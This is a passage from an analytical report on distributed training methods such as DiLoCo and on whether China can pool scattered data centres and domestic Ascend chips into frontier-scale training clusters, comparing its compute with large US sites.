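Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0 and two sites move it to 0.8 and 0.6. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so the outer gradient is their average, 0.3. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.7. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also accounts for movement in earlier rounds, so the parameter moves further if it has been falling steadily. Douillard and colleagues found that Nesterov momentum worked better than simple averaging.

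In the main DiLoCo experiment, the team trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight workers, groups of chips that stood in for separate sites, and merged their results every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of data and computation. This comparison probably favours DiLoCo somewhat, because the team tuned the outer optimiser but left the inner settings unchanged. A synchronous run that used the same computation for eight times as many updates, instead of for larger batches, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

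Merging less often did only mild harm. With 1,000 steps between merges, perplexity was 2.9 per cent higher than with 50. At 20 seconds a step, 1,000 steps is more than five hours of training between merges.

Adding workers helped less. Going from 8 to 16 lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.91, but with 64 it was 14.96, despite four times as much computation as with 16. This was a small model that had already trained on plenty of text, so a large one might make better use of the extra workers. Still, the result suggests that DiLoCo would suit a handful of large sites better than dozens of small ones.

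### Streaming and asynchronous versions

The original method sends all the parameters at once, so the links are idle for hundreds of steps and then overloaded. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and merges them at different times. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. This lowers the peak bandwidth as well as the average.

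A method that works on small models may fail on large ones, so researchers fit scaling laws, formulas that predict the results of larger runs from those of smaller ones. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) did this for DiLoCo and found no sign that the method fails as models grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, found the same pattern in a newer version. Quality improved predictably with larger models, larger batches and more text.

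In the newer version, sites also no longer have to wait for one another. Each site, or "learner", trains at its own pace and sends fragments of the model to a central program called the syncer. The syncer can proceed with one learner's results, but it uses any spare time to wait briefly for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since their last merge. In the main experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the learners exchanged one per step, so each fragment was merged every 24 steps.

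The table compares models trained with eight learners to synchronously trained models of the same size. The scores are average percentages on standard tests. The averages in the first row were calculated from the individual test scores, because the published averages for that model don't match those scores.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text: synchronous | Text: merged | Images: synchronous | Images: merged |
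|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Merging did not lower the two larger models' scores on text, and lowered scores on images by one or two points. Small differences like these are hard to interpret. After further training, one merged model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for its synchronous counterpart, but 35.4 on school mathematics, compared with 23.8. Merging is unlikely to have caused such a large improvement in mathematics, so much of the variation is probably noise. The Google team also cites Acker and colleagues (2025), who found that their own variant of DiLoCo did worse than synchronous training.

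Most of these experiments tested the algorithm rather than the effect of distance. To test it over real distances, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States. Douillard (2026) says in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that links of 2 to 5 Gb/s were enough and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a synchronous run would have bought more bandwidth. A more useful result is that the scattered learners ran at about the same speed as learners in a single data centre.

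In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model over eight data centres, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that synchronous training needed 198 Gb/s to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. Merging needed 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s if the learners compressed their updates from 16 bits per number to 4. In a test on a smaller model, this compression raised the error by only 0.09 per cent. Compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent, so there is little left to gain from simple compression.

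Separate learners can also lose less time to broken hardware than one synchronised cluster, because a failure stops only the learner it occurs in. The team simulated 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average. Eight learners kept 88 per cent of the computing time useful. Synchronous training kept 58 per cent if it could continue without the failed chips, and 27 per cent if it had to stop. But the simulated failure rate was high. Meta's Llama 3 run had about one interruption for every six years of chip time. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 did in the simulation. With 200,000 chips, synchronous training would have kept more than 80 per cent of its computing time useful.

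A company could also use this method to train on chips that are free only part of the time. In one experiment, the team doubled the number of learners for half of the computation and finished in 75 per cent of the usual time, which was the fastest possible. Quadrupling the learners cut the time to 62 per cent of usual. With synchronous training, doubling made the run about 2 per cent longer than adding no chips, because the new machines first had to receive the model and each gradient exchange took longer. In another test, two generations of Google's TPUs trained one model at different speeds without an obvious loss of quality. Both results make all of a company's chips more relevant to a single training run.

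### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because the chips that generate attempts at problems don't need to exchange results with one another. Each remote site receives a copy of the current model and a set of problems, and sends back its attempts. The central cluster uses them to update the model, then sends out the new parameters. A public example is INTELLECT-2, from the start-up Prime Intellect. The company had earlier pre-trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on computers contributed from many places.

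Nearly all of the traffic is new parameters sent to the remote sites. For the trillion-parameter model, sending 16 Tb of them every ten minutes would take about 27 Gb/s per site. If a site generated 100 million tokens in that time, at four bytes each, returning them would take only about 5 Mb/s.

However, remote sites always work with a slightly outdated model. The older their copy, the less their attempts show about what the current model does well or badly. A developer with slow links can send parameters less often, but the attempts will then come from older copies.

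The updates still need tightly connected chips, so remote sites can only generate and check attempts, which is about 40 per cent of the arithmetic by the earlier count. Chips such as the H20 would suit this work. The effect on a whole model depends on the share of the developer's compute that goes to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expected this share to be large in a 10 GW cluster, so it treated its example of pure pre-training as a worst case.

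### How far the public experiments are from frontier runs

The runs with the most published detail are much smaller than the ones that matter most for the comparison between countries.

| Run | Method | Parameters | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Several clusters, distance undisclosed |
| Nemotron-4 test | Synchronous | 340 billion | Two, about 1,000 km apart |
| Covenant-72B | Merging | 72 billion | Many, over the internet |
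| Google's 12B test | Merging | 12 billion | Eight learners in four US regions |

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* lists Covenant-72B, a 2026 project by Lidin and colleagues, among the variants of DiLoCo. Training Covenant-72B took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if its developers followed the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Grok 4 took about 800 times as much, according to Epoch's figures. Among Google's own experiments with a stated amount of training text, the largest trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or about 1/17,000 of Grok 4's total.

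Training over the internet is catching up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that such runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, which would close an 800-fold gap in a little over two years if the frontier stood still. But the frontier is moving, and Epoch thinks independent groups are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach it this decade. It considers training at that scale technically feasible, so the main obstacle for these groups is money.

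A large company already has the chips and could afford the fibre for synchronous training, and the signal delay is too short to matter much. OpenAI's use of several clusters for GPT-4.5 suggests that the engineering is manageable, at least over some distance. The company would still have the trouble of building and running the network, which it can avoid as long as it can find enough power at one site.

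Merging has been tested much less. Results are encouraging for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Nothing in physics prevents it from working on a model with trillions, but no one has published a test anywhere near that size, and the loss of quality can't be calculated in advance. Private experiments may have gone further. A developer with one huge cluster has little reason to take the risk, but one that has to combine several sites to get enough chips might accept a slightly worse model.

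Linking sites could increase the American lead as well as reduce it. According to Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, the Abilene site and the two Fairwater sites, all of which OpenAI uses, together have about 2.2 million H100e. If OpenAI could train one model on all three, the American lead over VNET's site in Ulanqab would be eighteenfold instead of twelvefold. However, Abilene belongs to Oracle, Microsoft uses part of Fairwater itself, and neither company has said its network connects all three.

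## Can China pool its scattered data centres?

China can already send small jobs to centres that have room for them, and one Chinese team has trained a 100-billion-parameter model on nine separate clusters. But nobody has shown publicly that China can combine enough chips to match the largest American sites. The bigger obstacles are that the chips belong to many owners, they come from several makers, and the best of them are probably already in use. Distance is a fairly minor obstacle.

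### How the capacity became scattered

In February 2022 the Chinese government launched "East Data, West Computing", a plan to process data from the crowded east in regions with cheap land, cool air and plentiful renewable power. It has eight hub regions and ten zones for data centres. According to Hanso, each hub set up its own group to lead construction, and the National Data Administration, which now coordinates the project, did not open until October 2023. By the end of 2024 Guizhou reported 55 EFLOPS of computing power, Horinger and Shaoguan about 51 each, and Qingyang 50. These totals may be measured at different numerical precisions, but no single hub seems to dominate.

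Some of the scattering began before the plan. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* traces Guizhou's campaign to attract data centres to 2013 and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei to 2016. Even within one zone, each company usually built its own data centres. Tencent and Huawei have separate centres in Guizhou, while state telecom operators and banks chose Horinger.

City governments added many more. More than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres in late 2025, according to Tao, and the central government encouraged them to build somewhat ahead of demand. Some provinces reportedly paid up to half the electricity costs of large centres that used Chinese chips. Officials also had reasons to build that had little to do with customers. Hanso cites reports that local governments sought subsidies and that struggling property investors put their money into data centres.

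*AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, describes China's high-end computing as "few, mixed, scattered". Export controls make the best Nvidia chips scarce, Chinese chipmakers follow different designs, and local construction projects spread the chips among cities. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory do 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year, about twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4. But dozens of developers share these chips and use them much of the time for inference.

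### Are the centres still idle?

In 2025 many centres had too few customers. Hanso cites a Beijing telecommunications association's finding that only 34 to 41 per cent of racks were in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei zones. Many western centres stored data instead of processing it. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, cites MIT Technology Review's report that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused at some facilities. The monthly rent for a server with H100s had fallen from 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

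By mid-2026, the complaint was about a shortage of capacity. Global Times (2026) reports that China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March, more than a thousand times the level two years earlier. The chief designer of Sugon 8000, a new machine in Zhengzhou with 100,000 AI chips, told the newspaper that the machine could help relieve a shortage of inference capacity.

Yet many chips may still be idle. In China Securities Journal's *从一度电到“一度算力”* (2026), Fang Lei, who chairs a company that rents out computing power, says high-performance capacity is tight. But he says most customers, apart from foundation-model developers, rarely use more than 20 per cent of their GPUs' capacity for a single business purpose. He compares them to someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. Fang's company charges by the amount of computing used, so he has a commercial reason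 to stress this waste.

Both accounts can be true because a rented chip may sit idle, and a rack can be in use while its chips are not. The reports of empty centres look out of date for good chips, but the 2026 reports give no occupancy rate to compare with the 34 to 41 per cent in the western zones. Occupancy also varies a lot between places, and the zone around Huawei's Horinger site had about 76 per cent of its racks in use. Idle capacity is harder to pool than the number of empty racks suggests, because those racks may contain no AI chips and customers have to be persuaded to give up unused hours on chips they have rented.

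### Sending jobs out and splitting one up

A scheduler can pool data centres by sending each job to whichever one has suitable chips free. The whole job then runs in one place, so the links between centres only have to carry its data and results. Splitting one training run among several centres is much harder, since the centres have to keep exchanging results throughout the run.

Most jobs are small enough to send whole to one data centre. 周 and colleagues describe a typical customer as a company that adapts an open model, such as one of DeepSeek's, to its own data. The job might take a few dozen chips for three days, and the customer cares about price and speed but not about where the chips are. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 98 per cent of language-model jobs needed fewer than 100 chips.

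Counting jobs understates how much computing the large ones use. Suppose 98 jobs use 100 chips each and two jobs use 10,000 each, all for the same length of time. The two large jobs take two-thirds of the total chip time. A network that can only send each job whole to a single data centre would help the 98 small jobs, but the two large ones would still need big clusters. It could help the large jobs indirectly by moving small jobs off the big clusters.

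周 and colleagues expect developers of the largest models to look for a single building, or at most two or three centres in the same city with the same owner and chips. They think these developers would move servers closer together, if necessary, rather than train across a wide area. The white paper's own system is aimed mainly at smaller company models.

### What the state networks do

The government plans to connect the hubs, city data centres and commercial capacity through a national integrated computing network. Hanso gives the National Data Administration's timetable for the underlying data infrastructure: pilot projects by 2026, coverage of large and medium-sized cities by 2028, and completion of the main structure by 2029.

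The network's monitoring and scheduling platform was already connected to about 70 per cent of the country's AI computing resources by 2026, according to a Xinhua report that Global Times cites. But a connected centre can report its capacity without letting an outsider assign work to it, so the platform may not be able to use all of those resources for a job.

Official documents describe a system more like a marketplace than a single computer. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* sets out a plan for one national node with regional and industry nodes below it. Each node would have a system for registering capacity, trading it and scheduling tasks. A government action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, set a goal of connecting the "public" computing resources of China's leading providers by 2026 and basically connecting all public capacity by 2028. "Public" presumably means capacity offered to outside customers, which would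 exclude chips that ByteDance or Alibaba keeps for its own models.

The National Supercomputing Internet is a related effort to link large computing centres and open them to more users. Sugon 8000, completed in July 2026, is connected to the network's core node in Zhengzhou. An analyst quoted by Global Times expects a national pool to benefit smaller companies and research institutions in particular.

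In an August 2025 white paper, Zhou and colleagues found that most scheduling platforms did little scheduling. Some let customers choose from one provider's list, and others matched buyers with sellers. Zhou's team knew of no successful system that could hide differences in owner, chip and location from the user, and they compared China's AI computing to many small wells instead of one large pool. They had a reason to be critical because they were promoting their own alternative, but the official timetable also implies that the work of pooling data centres was at an early stage.

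### Owners, chips and links

Ownership is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. Each operator has its own management software, internal network and billing system. Common standards can deal with these differences, and the government can order state-owned operators to adopt them. It is less clear why a private company would lend scarce chips to a rival. The government could pay or compel it to do so, but better training methods would not give it a reason to agree. 周 and colleagues say customers are also reluctant to rent from public clouds, because they worry about letting their data leave the company and do not trust the provider.

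Differences between chips are more of an engineering problem. Every chipmaker has its own software for arithmetic and communication, and a program written for one company's chips may fail or run slowly on another's. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented. The software appeared in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei has had to send engineers to help large customers convert their programs.

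Even when the software works, dividing work equally between chips of different speeds leaves the faster ones idle part of the time. Suppose a 90-layer model runs on two groups with the same number of chips, one of Ascend 910Bs and the other of Ascend 910Cs, which are rated twice as fast. If each group has 45 layers, the 910Cs are idle half the time. Giving the 910Bs 30 layers and the 910Cs 60 would, in theory, balance the load. 周 and colleagues propose software that measures each chip's speed, memory and links, then divides the layers accordingly.

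Government policy may slowly reduce this problem. Tao reports that new guidelines require state-supported data centres to use only Chinese chips, even if this means replacing foreign ones in projects already under way. Over time, fewer centres would mix Nvidia and Chinese chips, but more could mix different Chinese designs unless the government favours one supplier.

Small clusters have some advantages. Li and colleagues estimate that ten clusters of 1,000 chips need 240 network switches in total, while one cluster of 10,000 needs about 400. According to the conference slides for *Di-PS*, which use Epoch's data, about 85 per cent of clusters have fewer than 10,000 chips. A small cluster is a sensible purchase for an owner who runs small jobs, and is a drawback only for training a very large model.

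Developers can largely solve the problem of slow links by paying for faster ones. Hanso puts the price of a private 1 Gb/s line at about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75 per cent of the cost of some computing tasks. For a large training run, the share is much lower. Even at ten times that price, a 10 Gb/s line for each of nine clusters would cost about 14 million yuan a month. Ten thousand Ascend 910Bs would cost 1.2 billion yuan at the price Blablová and Rahman give, so a month's line rental is about 1 per cent of the price of the chips. High line prices are therefore a bigger problem for small customers sending data west than for a developer training across several sites by periodic merging.

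Scheduling needs the most central coordination. The Beijing association that Hanso cites blamed a lack of national technical guidance for mismatches, such as sending work written for GPUs to centres that have only ordinary processors. Standards can prevent such mismatches. A training run split across centres is harder to schedule because all the centres have to be available at the same time, or the software has to handle one dropping out.

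### The 98 per cent claim

Many sources repeat the claim that a Chinese network can pool data centres 2,000 km apart at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single one. The claim appeared in Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), a report on the official opening of the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI) on 3 December. The newspaper wrote that, for the same amount of computing power, pooling over 2,000 km "can reach" 98 per cent. CENI is a test network that links 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical connections. Introl calls it an AI supercomputer, which is misleading because the network carries data between computers.

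In the demonstration that day, the team sent 72 terabytes of observations from a radio telescope's data centre in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in about 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware reports a route of roughly 1,000 km and a speed close to 100 Gb/s. The Chinese report, however, describes a reserved channel of 50 Gb/s, at which the transfer would have taken 3.2 hours. The two speeds nearly agree if the higher figure includes a second, ordinary channel that carried data at 42 Gb/s. The claim that the transfer would have taken 699 days over the traditional internet assumes a connection of under 10 Mb/s.

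The test did show that the network can protect a reserved channel from congestion. When the team added 50 Gb/s of competing traffic, the reserved channel kept its speed, while the ordinary one fell below 1 Gb/s. This matters for training because one late message can hold up every chip.

There is much less evidence about training. Liu Yunjie, who leads the project, said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on CENI. With competing traffic and no reserved channel, each step would take over 20 seconds longer. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) repeats the 16-second figure but not the 98 per cent figure. Neither report gives the number or type of chips, the number of sites, or the efficiency of the single data centre used for comparison. Neither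 says that anyone completed all 500,000 steps.

Liu's figures allow a rough estimate of scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model would train on 2 trillion tokens and need 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training would take 93 days, with half a million steps of 16 seconds each and 4 million tokens per step. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 375 H100s, or roughly 1,000 Ascend 910Bs, could do this. Training Grok 4 took about 400 times as much computation.

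A 98 per cent result at that scale is believable, because the signal delay over 2,000 km is tiny compared with a 16-second step. NVIDIA reports 96 per cent for its own multi-site software. But the 98 per cent is relative to the same chips in one place. If they achieved only 20 per cent utilisation there, they would achieve 19.6 per cent when pooled.

Neither newspaper report names an outside group that repeated the measurement. A national committee judged that the project had met its construction goals, but that is not the same as checking this figure. The white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, where the project's researchers also work, includes a chapter of tests, so the claim may well rest on an experiment. Without an outside check or a published chip count, the figure is best read as a developer's result for a modest training run.

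### Chinese experiments over distance

Unlike the data-parallel designs that American companies have described, the white paper's method runs the pipeline across centres and keeps data parallelism inside each one. Each centre therefore needs to hold only some of the model's layers. 周 and colleagues estimate that a pipeline needs tens of Gb/s between centres, while exchanging gradients in a cluster of about 1,000 chips needs hundreds of Gb/s. The software sends one set of results while the chips calculate the next, and it moves the data through ordinary memory so that communication doesn't slow the AI chips down.

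The bandwidth requirement rises with the number of replicas, because each has its own pipeline. At 20 Gb/s per replica, a run with 128 replicas would need about 2.6 Tb/s. This approach suits a model trained on a few hundred chips better than one trained on 100,000.

Telecom operators have run several trials of training over distance.

| Experiment | Parameters | Chips | Distance | Reported efficiency |
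|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Tianjin | 175 billion | – | 120 km of fibre | Over 95% of one site |
| China Telecom pilot | 177 billion | 1,024 GPUs | 500 km of fibre | – |
| CENI claim | About 100 billion | – | 2,000 km | 98% of one site |
| *Di-PS* | 100 billion | About 10,000, mixed types | – | Under 6% of time lost |

MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports the first result. The trial used pipeline and data parallelism between two data centres. The article mentions sending signals back and forth in loops, so the buildings may be much closer together than 120 km. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* carries China Telecom's own announcement of the 500 km pilot.

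Researchers have also tested just the links. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1,000 km test between Nanjing and Beijing in which new switches raised throughput from 25 to 96 Gb/s. 周 and colleagues mention a trial by Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two telecom operators that combined different chips over 1,500 km. 周 and colleagues also complain that Chinese groups publish few details of such work and usually configure the systems by hand, and they say that none of the earlier trials joined centres with different owners.

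*Di-PS* is the strongest published evidence that China can pool mixed clusters. Researchers from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese defence university and a university in Singapore built the system, which uses a form of periodic merging through a central server. As in Google's newer version of DiLoCo, fast clusters don't have to wait for slow ones. For a 100-billion-parameter model, each exchange transfers about 400 GB, which takes just over five minutes on a 10 Gb/s line.

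Letting clusters work at different speeds can ruin a model, because some results arrive after the shared copy has changed. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model and four simulated clusters, the simplest version of this method failed to converge. *Di-PS* compares each update with earlier ones and reduces the influence of unusual updates. With this adjustment, training converged even when the clusters' speeds varied by up to 40 per cent.

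The team then used *Di-PS* in a 33-day production run with up to nine clusters, each with between 448 and 2,176 chips. The software handled six planned changes to the set of available clusters and 41 failures, 31 of them in one newly built cluster. Li and colleagues report that the software took up less than 6 per cent of each cluster's training time. That figure counts only lost time, and a merged model could also learn slightly less from the same computation.

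The run was still small. The nine clusters had 10,112 chips, but their combined 16-bit speed matched that of only about 3,300 H100s. VNET's site in Ulanqab has an estimated 37 times as much computing power. At 40 per cent utilisation, all nine clusters could have done at most 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 33 days, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. Li and colleagues also describe the clusters as belonging to a single training provider, so the run did not require rival owners to cooperate.

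### Could the state consolidate quickly?

The Chinese government has more power to consolidate data centres than most governments. State-owned telecom operators are among the largest investors in the hubs, and officials control subsidies, land and electricity connections. The government has required projects to replace foreign chips, which shows that it is willing to impose expensive changes. It also has a technical reason to consolidate, as Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend combining computing centres on a large scale to make up for weaker individual chips.

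China has been less successful at managing its existing centres. A national plan for 2021 to 2023 targeted 60 per cent rack use, but three of the western zones were far below that in 2025. Local officials built centres because their incentives rewarded building. Zhongwei now rewards builders only once they have found customers and installed equipment. That should prevent some new centres from standing empty, but it won't connect those already built.

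The state has done better at putting new chips in one place. Sugon 8000 has 100,000 chips in a single building, and work has begun on a second, similar machine. Directing future chips to large sites avoids most of the problems with ownership, software and network links, and could make the largest Chinese cluster grow much faster than total national compute.

Moving existing chips would take longer, because a large site needs buildings and power. At the efficiency Epoch assumes for the Ascend 910C, 500,000 H100e would need about 900 MW of IT power, four times as much as VNET's site. Envision's new campus in Ulanqab may have room for that many chips, so space may not be the limit.

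The amount of hardware is a bigger problem. Matching Colossus 2's late-November capacity of 1,475,000 H100e would take nearly half of the estimated 3.2 million H100e inside China in September 2026. Many of those chips are busy serving users, and others are H20s, which are poorly suited to training. In an emergency the government might commandeer them anyway and accept the loss of services. A more limited effort, such as joining several large sites with the same type of chip under one state-owned operator, seems achievable within a year or two. It would probably produce a cluster several times larger than China's largest current site but much smaller than Colossus 2.

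## Can Chinese-made chips work together in very large training clusters?

A Chinese company has probably trained a large language model on tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips working together. The best candidate is Meituan's training run on about 50,000 chips, which together were only about as fast as 19,000 H100s. Huawei is now installing a cluster with roughly seven times as much computing power. But no known public report describes training a language model on 100,000 or more Chinese-made chips.

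### Weaker chips in larger groups

Export controls keep Huawei out of the most advanced chip factories, so it tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in a 2025 speech summarised on Huawei's website that the company would build large systems with the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland". Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. In 4-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, according to Epoch AI.

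Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 supernode joins 384 older Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Its network is non-blocking, so all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second, less than half the rate in Nvidia's 72-chip server, but it can reach five times as many other chips at that speed.

Huawei's larger groups of chips, or supernodes, use a lot of electricity. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 of them would use about 23 MW, or 0.55 MW each. Each supernode provides about 290 H100e. A server with 72 B300s provides about 180 H100e and needs about 0.16 MW, at the efficiency Epoch assumes for that chip. Huawei's supernode therefore does 1.6 times as much computing but uses about three and a half times as much power. Chinese buyers may accept this because they have a greater shortage of chips than of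 electricity.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is a much bigger supernode, with 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't build a non-blocking network of this size, so it uses several layers. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and more switches connect eight of these groups. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, while messages between distant chips pass through links that many other chips share. Huawei advertises 1 terabyte per second per chip, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network. The data may arrive more slowly, and Huawei has not published measurements that would show by how much.

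This design suits mixture-of-experts models if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips. With the experts spread over more chips, each chip has fewer to store and run, which partly compensates for its low speed. On Nvidia's systems, by contrast, bandwidth falls ninefold once data leaves the 72-chip server.

Xu makes a stronger claim for Huawei's network, UnifiedBus. According to La República's *Ingenieros chinos crean una arquitectura informática* (2026), he argues that a million processors cannot work as one computer with the low bandwidth Nvidia provides between racks. The article puts that bandwidth at 200 gigabytes per second, compared with 800 for UnifiedBus. (Epoch's figure for Nvidia is 100, probably because it counts only one direction.) But Meta's test on 98,000 H100s showed that a training run doesn't need a fast connection between every pair of chips. Faster links between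 racks would give developers more freedom in dividing up a model, but they are not essential for using 100,000 chips.

### What Huawei has built

Huawei has announced far more than it has delivered. TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) reports plans for one cluster of over 500,000 chips and another of over a million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) describes the smaller one as 64 SuperPoDs in more than 10,240 cabinets, covering about 64,000 square metres.

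The table converts Huawei's systems to H100e using their rated 8-bit speeds.

| System | Chips | H100e | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | In use |
| Ascend 950 supernode | 1,024 | 520 | On sale as a cloud service |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,100 | Deliveries due by early 2027 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster, first version | 256,000 | 129,000 | Being installed and tested |
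| Atlas 950 SuperCluster, full size | 524,288 | 265,000 | Announced |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | Over 1 million | About 1 million | Announced |

The smaller systems are real products. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all are full-sized, 1,000 of them contain 384,000 chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes a 1,024-card Ascend 950 system that was due to go on sale in China on 30 September. Huawei showed a machine of the same size at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, according to Tao's *China's AI compute* (2026).

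In a September 2026 press release, Huawei (2026) said it was already deploying a 256,000-card cluster. If all the cards are on one campus, it will be slightly larger than VNET's site in Ulanqab and might be the largest cluster in China. But it's unclear how much of it is running. The SuperPoD was designed around the 950DT, the version of the chip with faster memory, and a full cluster would take about four-fifths of the 320,000 or so that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

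Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design company HiSilicon, explained the size of the cluster in a Q&A that Huawei (2026) published. He expects six or seven Chinese developers to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and said a cluster of this size would have enough memory for such models. He also called 200,000 cards a fairly conservative number for the power supply of a single Chinese campus. At the 910C's power consumption, 256,000 cards would need about 350 MW. Seven such clusters, one per developer, would take about 1.8 million cards, more than all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

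A million-chip cluster is further from being built. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* reports the engineers' claim that their design, called Peerium, can connect that many chips "one day". Even if Huawei builds such a cluster with Ascend 960s, it would have about two-thirds of the computing power Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

### Pangu and the Shenzhen cluster

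Huawei trains its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, which gives it a reason to tune its hardware and software for those models. Cunningham cites Huawei's report of 30 per cent utilisation for a Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 chips. That is below the 38 to 43 per cent Meta achieved with Llama 3, but above the utilisation of some recent runs on Nvidia chips. Huawei's engineers know the chips better than anyone, so other developers may struggle to reach 30 per cent.

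A public cluster in Shenzhen provides some evidence about reliability. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* describes a system of about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 10,600 H100e, which reached its present size in March 2026. The first part of the cluster, about a fifth of the total, achieved 93 per cent "linearity" when training a Pangu model with 718 billion parameters. This means that adding chips increased training speed by 93 per cent of the ideal amount. The figure doesn't measure how efficient the chips were to begin with, so utilisation could still have been low.

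The cluster's reported failure rate was 0.3 per thousand per day. If this counts failures per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 48 minutes, compared with every 30 minutes at Llama 3's rate. That would make these Ascend chips at least as reliable as Meta's H100s. But operators can define failures differently, and an interruption to a training job is not the same as a broken chip. DIGITIMES Asia also cautions that some technical details read more like engineering briefings than independently verified results.

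Most training runs on the Shenzhen cluster probably use only part of it. Nearly 50 companies, universities and research institutes signed up for its second phase, and 92 per cent of its capacity was in use. That leaves little room for one developer to use the whole cluster for months.

### Meituan's 50,000 chips

The strongest case for large-scale training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, best known for food delivery. *LongCat-2.0* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan says that it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", using more than 35 trillion tokens, and that training never went so wrong that it had to return to an earlier version of the model.

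The number of chips Meituan used is less certain than headlines suggest. Cunningham attributes the figure of more than 50,000 to Meituan. But XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says that the official material gives neither the number of cards nor their type, and traces the common claim of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs to Chinese media and inferences made online. GMT8 Press (2026) quotes unnamed insiders who say the number was between 50,000 and 60,000. A figure around 50,000 is plausible, but it probably doesn't come from several independent sources.

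The chips are also unlikely to be 910Cs. Meituan said that memory was the main bottleneck and that each chip had less than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800, while a 910C has 128 GB. Cunningham therefore suggests the Ascend 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar Chinese chip. The 910B has half the rated speed of the 910C, so 50,000 of them would provide about 19,000 H100e, a little over 1 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity in November.

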